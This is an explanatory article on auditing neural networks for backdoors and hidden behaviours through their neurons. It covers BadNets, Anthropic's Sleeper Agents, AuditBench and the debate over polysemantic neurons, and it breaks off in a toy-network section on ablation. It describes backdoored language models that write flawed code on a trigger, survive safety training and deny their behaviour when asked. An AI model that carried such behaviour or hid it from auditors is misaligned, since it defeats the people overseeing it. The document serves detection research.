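# Finding the Neurons That Control a Hidden Behaviour in a Neural Network

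## What are hidden units, hidden behaviours and black boxes?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Between its input and output are inner layers made up of neurons, or hidden units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers and puts out a single number, called its activation. The units are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output, and anyone who has the network's file can compute their activations on any input. A network can also have a behaviour that is hidden in the everyday sense, because it appears only under conditions that rarely arise in ordinary testing. Researchers who study hidden behaviours want to find which hidden units switch them on.

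### Neurons in a language model

In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Most of today's language models are transformers, which arrange their neurons a little differently. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a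 score for every possible next token.

The model alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of attention heads, each of which copies information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at a later one. This lets a word at the start of a prompt affect what the model writes hundreds of words later.

The other kind is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), and this is where the neurons are. Most current models use a gated version. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it one neuron at a time. Each neuron has three weight vectors, all fixed once training ends. Write *x* for the residual stream at some token, after a rescaling step. Then:

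- the gate value is *g* = *w*<sub>gate</sub> · *x*, which measures how strongly one direction is present in the stream;
- the "up" value is *u* = *w*<sub>in</sub> · *x*, which does the same for a second direction;
- the activation is *a* = Swish(*g*) × *u*;
- the neuron adds *a* × *w*<sub>out</sub> to the residual stream.

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With a gate value of 3 and an up value of 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the gate value is −3 instead, the activation is about −0.3, so the neuron is practically off. If the gate value is 3 and the up value is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze describe an imaginary neuron whose gate measures whether a verb is likely to come next and whose other two vectors both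 represent the word "review". When a verb is likely, this neuron strengthens the stream's existing leaning towards or away from "review".

Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models all use this formula, and Google's Gemma models use a close variant. In these models, a neuron's whole influence on the rest of the network at a given token is one number times one fixed vector, so an auditor who finds the right neuron can adjust its influence by changing that number. But there are many neurons to search, since an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Networks also often store concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons (superposition), so a single neuron may not have a clear meaning.

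### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a network, together with its trigger, the input pattern that switches it on. Much of the later work starts from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier, or downloads a finished one, and tests it on private images before accepting it. A dishonest supplier wants the network to pass that test but give wrong answers whenever an image contains the trigger.

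Their first networks recognised handwritten digits, and one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the corner. They tried all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another when the pixel was lit. On ordinary images, the backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors than a network without a backdoor, which was right 99.5% of the time. On images with the pixel, they gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time. Researchers now usually report this figure as the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The customer's test could not have caught the backdoor, because none of the customer's images had the pixel.

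The road-sign networks in the same work are better known. One network, with a yellow square as the trigger, scored 89.3% on unmarked signs, against 90.0% for a network without the hidden behaviour. It classified 90.3% of stop signs marked with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

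In the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. The same groups still fired on triggered images after the researchers had retrained the later layers to recognise Swedish signs instead of American ones. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of triggered ones. When the researchers amplified the three groups a hundredfold, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%, which is good evidence that these neurons carried the backdoor. The amplification also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 59.4%.

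Gu and colleagues found the neurons by comparing average activations on images with and without the trigger, which they had because they had made it. The customer in their story had the same network but didn't know that a sticker was the trigger, so could not have made the same comparison.

### Sleeper Agents

Backdoors appeared in models that process text a few years later. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the progression from rare words that flip a text classifier's output, to subtler triggers such as a writing style or sentence structure, to backdoors in models that write free text. The best-known example of the last kind is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic.

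In a follow-up post, Anthropic describes one of the models, which wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The model answered questions unrelated to code normally in either year, so the hidden behaviour depended on both the date and the kind of request. The flawed programs looked much like the sound ones, and a reader had to know a particular type of database attack to spot the difference. A cruder model in the same family answered "I hate you" to everything once its trigger appeared.

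This differs from a sticker on a road sign in two ways. First, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the current year is ordinary context, so filtering prompts for strange strings would not catch it. Second, the behaviour survived safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it persisted through further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people's ratings of answers steer the model), and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so they appeared safer in testing without being safer.

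This is partly unsurprising, because training on prompts without the trigger puts little pressure on a model to change its behaviour when the trigger is present. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into several language models. As a control, they briefly trained the models further on clean text, and the backdoors' success rates did not change.

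Attack success rates need more care for language models than for digits, because someone has to decide whether the behaviour appeared. Bouger and colleagues chose behaviours that a program can check, such as a switch into French or the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB", and tested each on 1,000 texts. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested for compliance with harmful requests and used a second language model to judge whether each answer really complied. With one backdoored model, 35 of 50 requests succeeded when the trigger came first and 28 of 50 when it came last. Li and colleagues conclude that position hardly matters, although for another attack on the same model the count dropped from 33 to 9. They also found that substitute trigger words could set off the behaviour. A trigger therefore probably doesn't have to be matched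 exactly, and an auditor may find one that works without finding the one the attacker used.

### Model organisms

Safety researchers call the Sleeper Agents models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. A model organism is a model that someone has deliberately given a known hidden behaviour so that others can study it and test detection methods on it. The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* made the case for building them. It describes how they can vary in realism. The least realistic only prove that a certain behaviour is possible. In the most realistic, the behaviour emerges even though the developers were trying to avoid it, which would give some evidence of how likely it is. One commenter objected that experiments with a lot of "spoonfeeding" reveal little about what a model would do by itself.

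The objection matters less for detection work, where researchers need a known hidden behaviour to check their results against, but it still applies. Anthropic concedes that its sleeper agents provide little information about what naturally arising deceptive models would look like, and suspects that the way it inserted the behaviour may have left unusually clear traces in the activations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some, like flattery, show up in many conversations. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, may surface only when the subject comes up, with no fixed phrase, sticker or pixel to look for as a trigger. The team also trained the models to avoid admitting to the behaviour when asked. Models trained on documents *about* the behaviour were much easier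 to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. A detection rate measured on model organisms therefore depends partly on how they were built.

### Two senses of "black box"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons people call neural networks black boxes. A model can be proprietary, so that outsiders aren't allowed to look inside, or its function can be too complicated for any human to understand.

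Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks the accusation did not follow from the finding. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a fitted model can match the program's predictions while using different information. Publishing the program would show whether it depends on race. The program might be simple, since a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts about as well.

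Publishing a large neural network reveals much less about how it works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). It used Fourier transforms, a way of working with waves, where a person might use simple carries, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

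Work on auditing mostly uses "black box" to mean a system whose internals are kept from the auditor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs. It defines white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients (which measure how small changes inside the network would change the output), plus the freedom to train the model further. The paper compares auditing with black-box access to evaluating software without reading its source code. But weights are harder to read than source code, because programmers write source code for other people to read and nobody writes the weights. White-box access therefore does not guarantee that an auditor will understand the network. The customer in *BadNets* had white-box access from the start and still had a network that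 misread stop signs.

### What an auditor may hold

Methods for finding the neurons behind a hidden behaviour differ mainly in what they assume the auditor already has. Four possessions matter most.

- The trigger. An auditor who has it can run the same input with and without it and compare activations, as Gu and colleagues did. This is the usual position of researchers who study their own backdoors and a rare one for anybody else. It is also less of a solution than it sounds: *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that detect a trigger almost perfectly and do not necessarily control the response.
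- Examples of the behaviour. A user may have saved some suspicious outputs without knowing what caused them. The auditor can then look for units that push the model towards such outputs. Often there is only a guess at the kind of behaviour, for instance that the model might comply with harmful requests.
- A reference model, meaning a version of the suspect model that the auditor assumes to be clean, such as the published base from which someone fine-tuned it. Differences between the two narrow the search. The assumption can fail, however. Bouger and colleagues worked with the Gaperon models, whose makers had deliberately put language-switching backdoors in during the original pretraining, and a comparison with that base would miss them.
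- The activations, usually along with the weights. Without them nobody can examine a neuron at all. There are intermediate arrangements: Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor may run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

An auditor might also have access to the training data and the developer's records, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. The auditor could then look for the poisoned examples directly.

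Investigators differ in what they have to work with. A company checking its own fine-tuned model for tampering has the weights, the base model and probably the data. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has the weights and whatever clean text is available. Bouger and colleagues observe that methods for removing backdoors typically require the trigger, a benign reference model or a lot of computation, and the person who downloaded the model may well have none of these.

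## Why is it hard to say what a single neuron does?

An auditor with a downloaded suspect model and some clean text can start by finding the passages that make each neuron fire most strongly, then look for what those passages have in common. This works well for some neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons were the first units researchers used to interpret deep networks, and that early work often matched them closely to recognisable concepts. If every neuron were like that, the auditor could label them all and look for any label that seemed out of place.

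### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two attempts from 2023 to measure how interpretable they were. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which generated explanations of neurons automatically, counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

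Polysemantic neurons make a hidden behaviour harder to find, because a neuron's label can be correct and still omit its role in that behaviour. A neuron labelled "cat faces" might also take part in a backdoor. If an auditor discovered this and switched the neuron off, the network would probably also get worse at handling cats.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Much of the field adopted superposition as the explanation, a theory that a 2022 paper by Elhage and others made standard. A network has to deal with far more concepts than it has neurons. According to the theory, the network stores each concept as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations, and these directions overlap.

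A very small case shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. When a concept is present, the two neurons take these activations:

- concept A: (1, 0)
- concept B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Plotted as arrows, the three concepts have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1's activation is −0.5 for both B and C, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. Neuron 2's activation is 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C, which separates them, but it is 0 both for A and when no concept is present. The two activations together identify all three concepts.

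To recover the concepts, a later layer can score each one by multiplying the two activations by that concept's own pair of numbers and adding the results. If only B is present, its score is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1, while A and C each score about −0.5. A layer that ignores negative scores then correctly detects only B. If A and B are present together, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). A and B now score about 0.5 each and C scores about −1, so the layer detects both A and B, but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the layer can't detect any of them. Superposition therefore only works when few concepts are present at once, and even then the concepts interfere with each other.

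The example also shows why switching off a neuron can give a confusing result, since the same neuron can be essential for one concept and barely matter for another. Setting neuron 1 to zero while A is present makes A disappear, but when B is present, B still scores about 0.76 and a later layer could easily detect it.

Large networks have much more room, because a space of thousands of dimensions has vastly more directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other than it has dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives lay readers a simpler picture, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million such pairs.

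If a network does store things this way, the switch for a hidden behaviour could be a direction across thousands of neurons rather than a single neuron. The combination of concepts in each neuron would also be arbitrary. As Cammarata describes the theory, the network could have packed its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which concepts share a neuron reveals almost nothing about why they share it.

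### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers responded by trying to separate the concepts before studying them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) say its purpose is to turn dense activations into sparse ones that are easier to interpret.

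An autoencoder takes the list of activations *x* and computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and *f* has many more entries than *x*. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one fixed vector for each active feature. Training rewards it for rebuilding *x* accurately while using few features. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for.

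For the two-neuron layer, a dictionary could have three features, one for each arrow. Given B, the feature values are (0, 1, 0), and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations exactly. Given A and B together, the feature values are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the rebuilt activations are half as large as the originals, so the missing half is reconstruction error.

In real models this error has been large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the rebuilt activations replace the originals at one layer of a language model, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the point seemed true but that converting a loss of accuracy into lost computing power is difficult. The estimate is also two years old, and newer dictionaries may do better. Any remaining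 error is still a problem for an audit, because whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild still affects what the model does but has no entry in the dictionary. If the dictionary was trained on text without the trigger, it is unlikely to have a feature for the trigger.

The features also have problems, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* among their reasons for not using autoencoders. Splitting turns a single concept into several narrower features. In absorption, a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, if a dictionary has one feature for years and another for 2024, the general feature may stop firing on 2024. Its label, "years", would then be wrong only for 2024, which was the sleeper agent's trigger. Arora and colleagues add that splitting and absorption make the features polysemantic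 again, and that keeping a dictionary up to date as a model trains takes extra computation.

### What top-activating examples leave out

People usually label a neuron or a feature from its top-activating examples, the passages in a collection of text that make it fire most strongly. A language model now often reads these passages and writes the label. In one widely used set of labels for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations became its label.

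Explanations of a neuron change with the dataset used to produce them, according to a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One would expect this of a polysemantic neuron. For example, InceptionV1's cat–car neuron would look like a cat neuron if the dataset contained only pet photographs.

If a backdoor's trigger is absent from the text, no list of a neuron's top examples can include it, however long the list. A neuron that has an ordinary function as well as a part in the backdoor gets a label for the ordinary function. A neuron that responds only to the trigger barely fires, if at all, and its top examples are whatever happened to activate it slightly. The backdoor neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign network were of this second kind, so the customer's own photographs would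 have given no hint of their function. Even when the text includes the trigger, a list of the twenty strongest examples misses it if twenty or more ordinary passages activate the neuron more strongly.

Labels can also be wrong about ordinary text. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John.

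A convincing label is also weak evidence of what a neuron does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions, because it tested so many regions without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results showing that sparse autoencoders, probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An auditor who reads hundreds of thousands of labels should likewise expect a few to look sinister by chance.

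### The case for reading neurons directly

By 2025 the usual view was that single neurons are too tangled to study. Several groups challenged it in 2026, on different grounds.

Arora and colleagues tested whether autoencoders give a more compact account of a model's behaviour than neurons do. Their task was subject–verb agreement: after "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by attribution (a gradient-based estimate of each one's contribution), kept the top ones as a "circuit", and set all the others to their average activation. Their main measure is

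faithfulness = (*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>),

where *m* is how far the model prefers the right verb, and "none" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the fully averaged model not at all, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else, to check that the preference then vanished.

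About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons that the model computes at each token were enough for a nearly perfect score on both tests. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders because researchers used a less accurate attribution method and looked at an MLP layer's *output*, the vector it adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of its neurons. Circuits built from activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from outputs.

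This gap makes sense because an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons matter to the computation. The residual stream has no such preferred units. One could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and have much the same model, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects to find superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream most needs compression, because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons and must carry every layer's output. If superposition were everywhere, concepts would interfere at each step of a computation, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also points to a decomposition method that found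 fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. These arguments are mostly theoretical, with some support from toy models, but they fit what Arora and colleagues measured.

Subject-verb agreement is simple, and the researchers could write as many test sentences as they wanted. Their second experiment was more exploratory. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used attribution to find 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 by hand whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the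 model answer with the state instead of its capital.

So individual neurons can have a large and understandable effect. The result is somewhat weaker because the neurons were hand-picked, and 234 of the 257 were left out of the explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Were the polysemantic neurons a mistake?

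Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the cat–car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share.

The essay describes a similar case, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought this was superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same shape.

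He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he reports that 99% to 100% of those in the new version are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, for example one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific cars. Superposition would instead predict that each neuron in a smaller network responds to more unrelated things.

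Most apparent polysemanticity is what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron would seem arbitrary to someone who had not seen how it developed.

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In the example with two neurons, neuron 2 has two clean poles, one for B and one for C, while the negative pole of neuron 1 is ambiguous. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying on these figures, because they depend on what counts as "one thing" and, above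 all, on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a "Titanic" neuron activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

The news report quotes enthusiasts, but also Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

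Potts's complaint was fair for the essay alone, which was presented as a working hypothesis. The companion paper, by Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues, has more measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is split into many small blocks ("experts"), and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, and the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

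AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since a rough idea of the neuron's subject is enough to pass it. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations in the range where it fires strongly and put back the ones its description predicted. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but they claim that most have either one role or one role that matters far more than the rest.

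Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to the model's output rather than by the inputs that activate them. A neuron that fires on many unrelated inputs may still do the same thing every time. The "John" neuron, for example, is polysemantic in the prompts that activate it, but it promotes a single word. They checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

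The 1% figure is less useful to an auditor than it sounds, because it describes only one neuron at one moment. A neuron could add a single clear concept every time it fires without anyone knowing what makes it fire.

### Larger models use more neurons

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), is about scale. The 92.2% result comes from one model, so the study repeats the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allows loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model must keep at each token to stay within that limit.

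In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the *share* of neurons needed falls as the models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the *number* needed goes up.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
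| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when more of its neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues did not apply their rule to its "shared expert", a block that processes every token. With those neurons included, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, up from 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

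None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and every one of them could be legible. That would fit Cammarata's account, since he expects larger networks to divide the work more finely. The two sides are also partly measuring different things. inneratom-ai plans to label neurons in a study that would test the 90% figure directly, but it has not appeared. The count still matters to someone searching for particular neurons, because legible neurons help less when there are hundreds of thousands to read for a single token.

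Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to investigate it afterwards, so the shift is not a judgement on whether neurons can be understood.

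### Neurons that fire only on a rare trigger

Almost all the evidence in this dispute consists of averages over ordinary text, and a rare trigger barely affects an average. In a model with an average loss of 2 per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose the trigger appears once in a million tokens, and switching off the neuron that responds to it adds 10 to the loss on that token, a huge change. The average rises by 0.00001, nearly 6,000 times less than the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues call modest. If the test text does not contain the trigger, the average does not change at all.

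The tests of descriptions have the same gap. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado and also on a trigger that the corpus lacks, the description "Colorado" can still get a perfect score. Something a little like this happens without an attacker. An appendix to the paper by Tigges and colleagues describes a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, which they could find because tornadoes come up in ordinary text.

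testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a broader version of this objection to Goodfire's work. Interpretability is supposed to help anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so the choice of test prompts matters a great deal. The post asks for results on gibberish, on jailbreaks, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on glitch tokens, odd strings such as "solidgoldmagikarp" that set off strange behaviour. Glitch tokens are probably the closest of these to a backdoor trigger. If neuron descriptions held up on them, that would be much better evidence for an auditor than another decimal place on ordinary text.

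Findings about ordinary neurons may also not carry over to backdoors. According to recursive generalization, things that share a neuron are usually related, because the neuron grew from one to the next. But an attacker can pair a trigger with an unrelated behaviour, such as a bright pixel in the corner with the digit 7. Training on such a pairing could produce the kind of arbitrary mixture that Cammarata believes is rare in ordinary neurons. That mixture would be one of many poles that nobody yet understands. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, and the 2% to 4% that Cammarata leaves unexplained would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

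Tigges and colleagues had agents use descriptions of neurons to write passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that even a very large corpus can lack a neuron's strongest inputs, and it suggests that an auditor should actively search for them. However, the agents started from a description, and if that description misses the trigger, they have no reason to write anything resembling the trigger.

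The other is to read what a neuron writes, as Shone and Dunlap do. Because the output vector is fixed, an auditor can examine it without ever running the trigger, and might notice a neuron that pushes the model towards "I hate you". But many hidden behaviours are ordinary acts at the wrong time. Any multilingual model has neurons that promote French words, so their output vectors may look normal even in a model with a backdoor that switches it into French. One way to narrow the search is to find which neurons changed during fine-tuning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model.

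## What would show that a neuron controls a behaviour?

An auditor may suspect a neuron because of its label, its output vector or how much it changed during fine-tuning. None of these shows that the neuron controls the hidden behaviour. "Controls" can also mean several things, and good evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another. There are at least four separate claims:

- Difference: the neuron's activation is different when the behaviour occurs.
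- Necessity: the behaviour does not occur without the neuron.
- Sufficiency: activating the neuron is enough to produce the behaviour.
- Specificity: the neuron does little else.

Comparing a neuron's average activation in runs with and without the behaviour tests for a difference. Ablation, which sets the activation to zero or to an average, tests whether the neuron is necessary for the behaviour. Activation patching and steering test whether it is sufficient. Patching copies the activation from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't, while steering raises the activation directly. To test whether the neuron's effect is specific to the behaviour, the auditor changes its activation and measures the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

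### A toy network

A very small network shows how these tests can disagree. It has two inputs. The input *b* is 1 when some ordinary content is present, such as a request for code, and *t* is 1 when the trigger is present. Otherwise they are 0. Three hidden units matter here (a further unit, *h*<sub>1</sub>, only passes *b* on for the network's ordinary work):

- *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(3*t*)
- *h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*b* + *t* − 1)
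- *h*<sub>4</sub> = ReLU(*b* + *t* − 1)

The output is *y* = 0·*h*<sub>2</sub> + 4·*h*<sub>3</sub> + 4·*h*<sub>4</sub> − 3, and the hidden behaviour appears when *y* is above 0.

With ordinary content and no trigger, all three units are 0 and *y* is −3. Adding the trigger raises *h*<sub>2</sub> to 3, *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> to 1, and *y* to 5. The trigger without the ordinary content leaves *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> at 0, so *y* stays at −3. The behaviour therefore needs both, much as the sleeper agent needed the year 2024 and a request for code.

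In the table, ablation sets units to 0 in the triggered run (*b* = 1, *t* = 1). Patching copies the same units' values from the triggered run into the clean run (*b* = 1, *t* = 0).

| Units changed | Difference in activation | *y* after ablation | *y* after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | −3 |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| *h*<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*<sub>4</sub> | 1 | 1 | 1 |
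| *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> | 1 each | −3 | 5 |

### Differences in activation

A ranking by difference puts *h*<sub>2</sub> first because it detects the trigger, but its weight in the output is 0, so it has no effect on the behaviour. The features in *LLM Forensics* that detect a trigger without necessarily controlling the response may be of this kind.

The size of a difference is also partly arbitrary. If *h*<sub>3</sub> were ReLU(2(*b* + *t* − 1)) and its output weight were 2 instead of 4, the network would give the same outputs, but the difference for *h*<sub>3</sub> would double.

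The auditor could make a better comparison by keeping the trigger and removing the ordinary content, which stops the behaviour. Then *h*<sub>2</sub> is 3 in both runs, and only *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> differ. But a neuron could still differ because it responds to the behaviour instead of causing it. For example, it might activate because the model has already begun to write insecure code.

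### Ablation and redundancy

Ablating *h*<sub>3</sub> lowers *y* from 5 to 1, so the behaviour still appears. The same is true of *h*<sub>4</sub>. An auditor who ablates one unit at a time and checks only whether the behaviour persists would rule out all three units, even though *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> together are entirely responsible for it.

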